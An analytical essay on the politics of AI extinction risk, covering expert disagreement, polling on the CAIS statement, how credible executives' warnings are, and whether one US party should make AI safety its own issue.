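Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligence, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues think evidence could narrow such disagreements, but warn that they may become conflicts over identity and values.

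I find the warning more convincing than the hope. The parties are far apart on whether people are warming the planet, and that is also a question about causes. The guests are mostly experts and technology executives on a science show, where we would expect more forecasts and fewer moral arguments than at a town meeting. The paper does suggest that AI experts aren't already divided by values in a way that would make a party split inevitable.

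### Have the cross-party statements changed opinion?

There is little sign that expert warnings about AI have changed people's minds. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which scientists and company heads signed, said that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed, but this doesn't show that the statement changed anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low afterwards, and hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

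The most common reason people gave for disagreeing, mentioned by 36 percent of them, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change, which the 2023 statement had left off its list. This complicates the advice to keep AI warnings separate from other causes. Linking AI risk to climate change would probably put off Republicans, but ranking it higher seems to put off some of the people most inclined to worry about catastrophes.

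Pew's surveys before and after the 2025 statement also show no obvious effect, though the many other events that year could have hidden a modest one. Researchers could test for an effect by showing people the statement with Bannon's name, Rice's, both or neither.

The alliance may also be weaker than the signatures suggest. Saunders points out that AI's critics in the two parties agree on who is to blame but want quite different remedies. A call for a ban that doesn't settle who would enforce it, or whether it requires a treaty, leaves out the questions the parties disagree on most.

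### When the warning comes from the company

AI executives who warn of catastrophe look like unexpected messengers, because companies rarely frighten their own customers. Suppose Carl thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is a serious danger. He might think an executive would issue such a warning 30 percent of the time if the danger were real and 5 percent of the time if it weren't. The warning should then make him 86 percent sure that the danger is real. But if he decides that executives use warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, or to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, he might raise the 5 percent to 25. The warning should then make him only 55 percent sure.

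Researchers don't seem to have tested how the public reacts to such warnings. Toscano and Stone did ask people about statements by several prominent figures, without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo that the builders of AI must develop moral judgment as part of their work. Only 38 percent agreed with a statement about scientific progress by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. But Altman's statement was hopeful, and without names the survey couldn't test the effect of a speaker's credibility. When Pope Francis spoke about climate under his own name, conservatives rated him lower for it.

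The evidence on trust is indirect and unfavorable to AI companies. In a June 2025 survey of five countries, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42 percent of respondents thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group that favors regulation, found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent.

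A believable warning could also reassure people. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that Americans who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulation. This is a correlation, but Republicans now trust the companies more than Democrats do, so they may take an executive's warning as a sign that responsible people are handling the problem. Democrats may accept the danger and conclude that the executive can't be trusted with it. Industry warnings could then worry both parties but divide them further on what to do.

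### The case for letting one party own it

In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't rank it as an important issue (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Politicians can safely ignore a danger that voters acknowledge but don't vote on. A party that adopts an issue gives it staff, money, candidates and a place on the agenda when the party wins, and joining a coalition is much easier than building one.

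The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier come close to calling for one party to make AI safety its own issue. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026), they argue that Trump's order against state AI laws clarified where the political factions stand, and they want leaders to take a strong position. In practice, a strong position against the president's policy would come mostly from Democrats.

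Their best climate example is the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, which Democrats passed in 2022 without a Republican vote. In 2025 Republicans cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits without a Democratic vote, so the law's opponents can cite it too. But the Affordable Care Act, which also passed without Republican votes in 2010, survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017.

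One party would find it harder to pass a law alone on AI safety than on climate. Democrats passed the 2022 act through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but covers only taxes and spending. Compulsory tests for AI models would probably face a filibuster, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Until then, Democrats can pass rules alone only in the states they control, which is one reason the fight over limiting state laws matters so much.

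The choice between the strategies therefore depends partly on when the danger arrives. People who expect dangerous systems before 2029 need Republican votes in Congress, so they have good reason to avoid making AI safety a Democratic cause. People who expect them later might accept a party fight to get a strong law, even if the other party would repeal it after a few years. Such a law would help more with AI than with climate if the most dangerous period were short, because emissions cuts have to last for decades to do much good.
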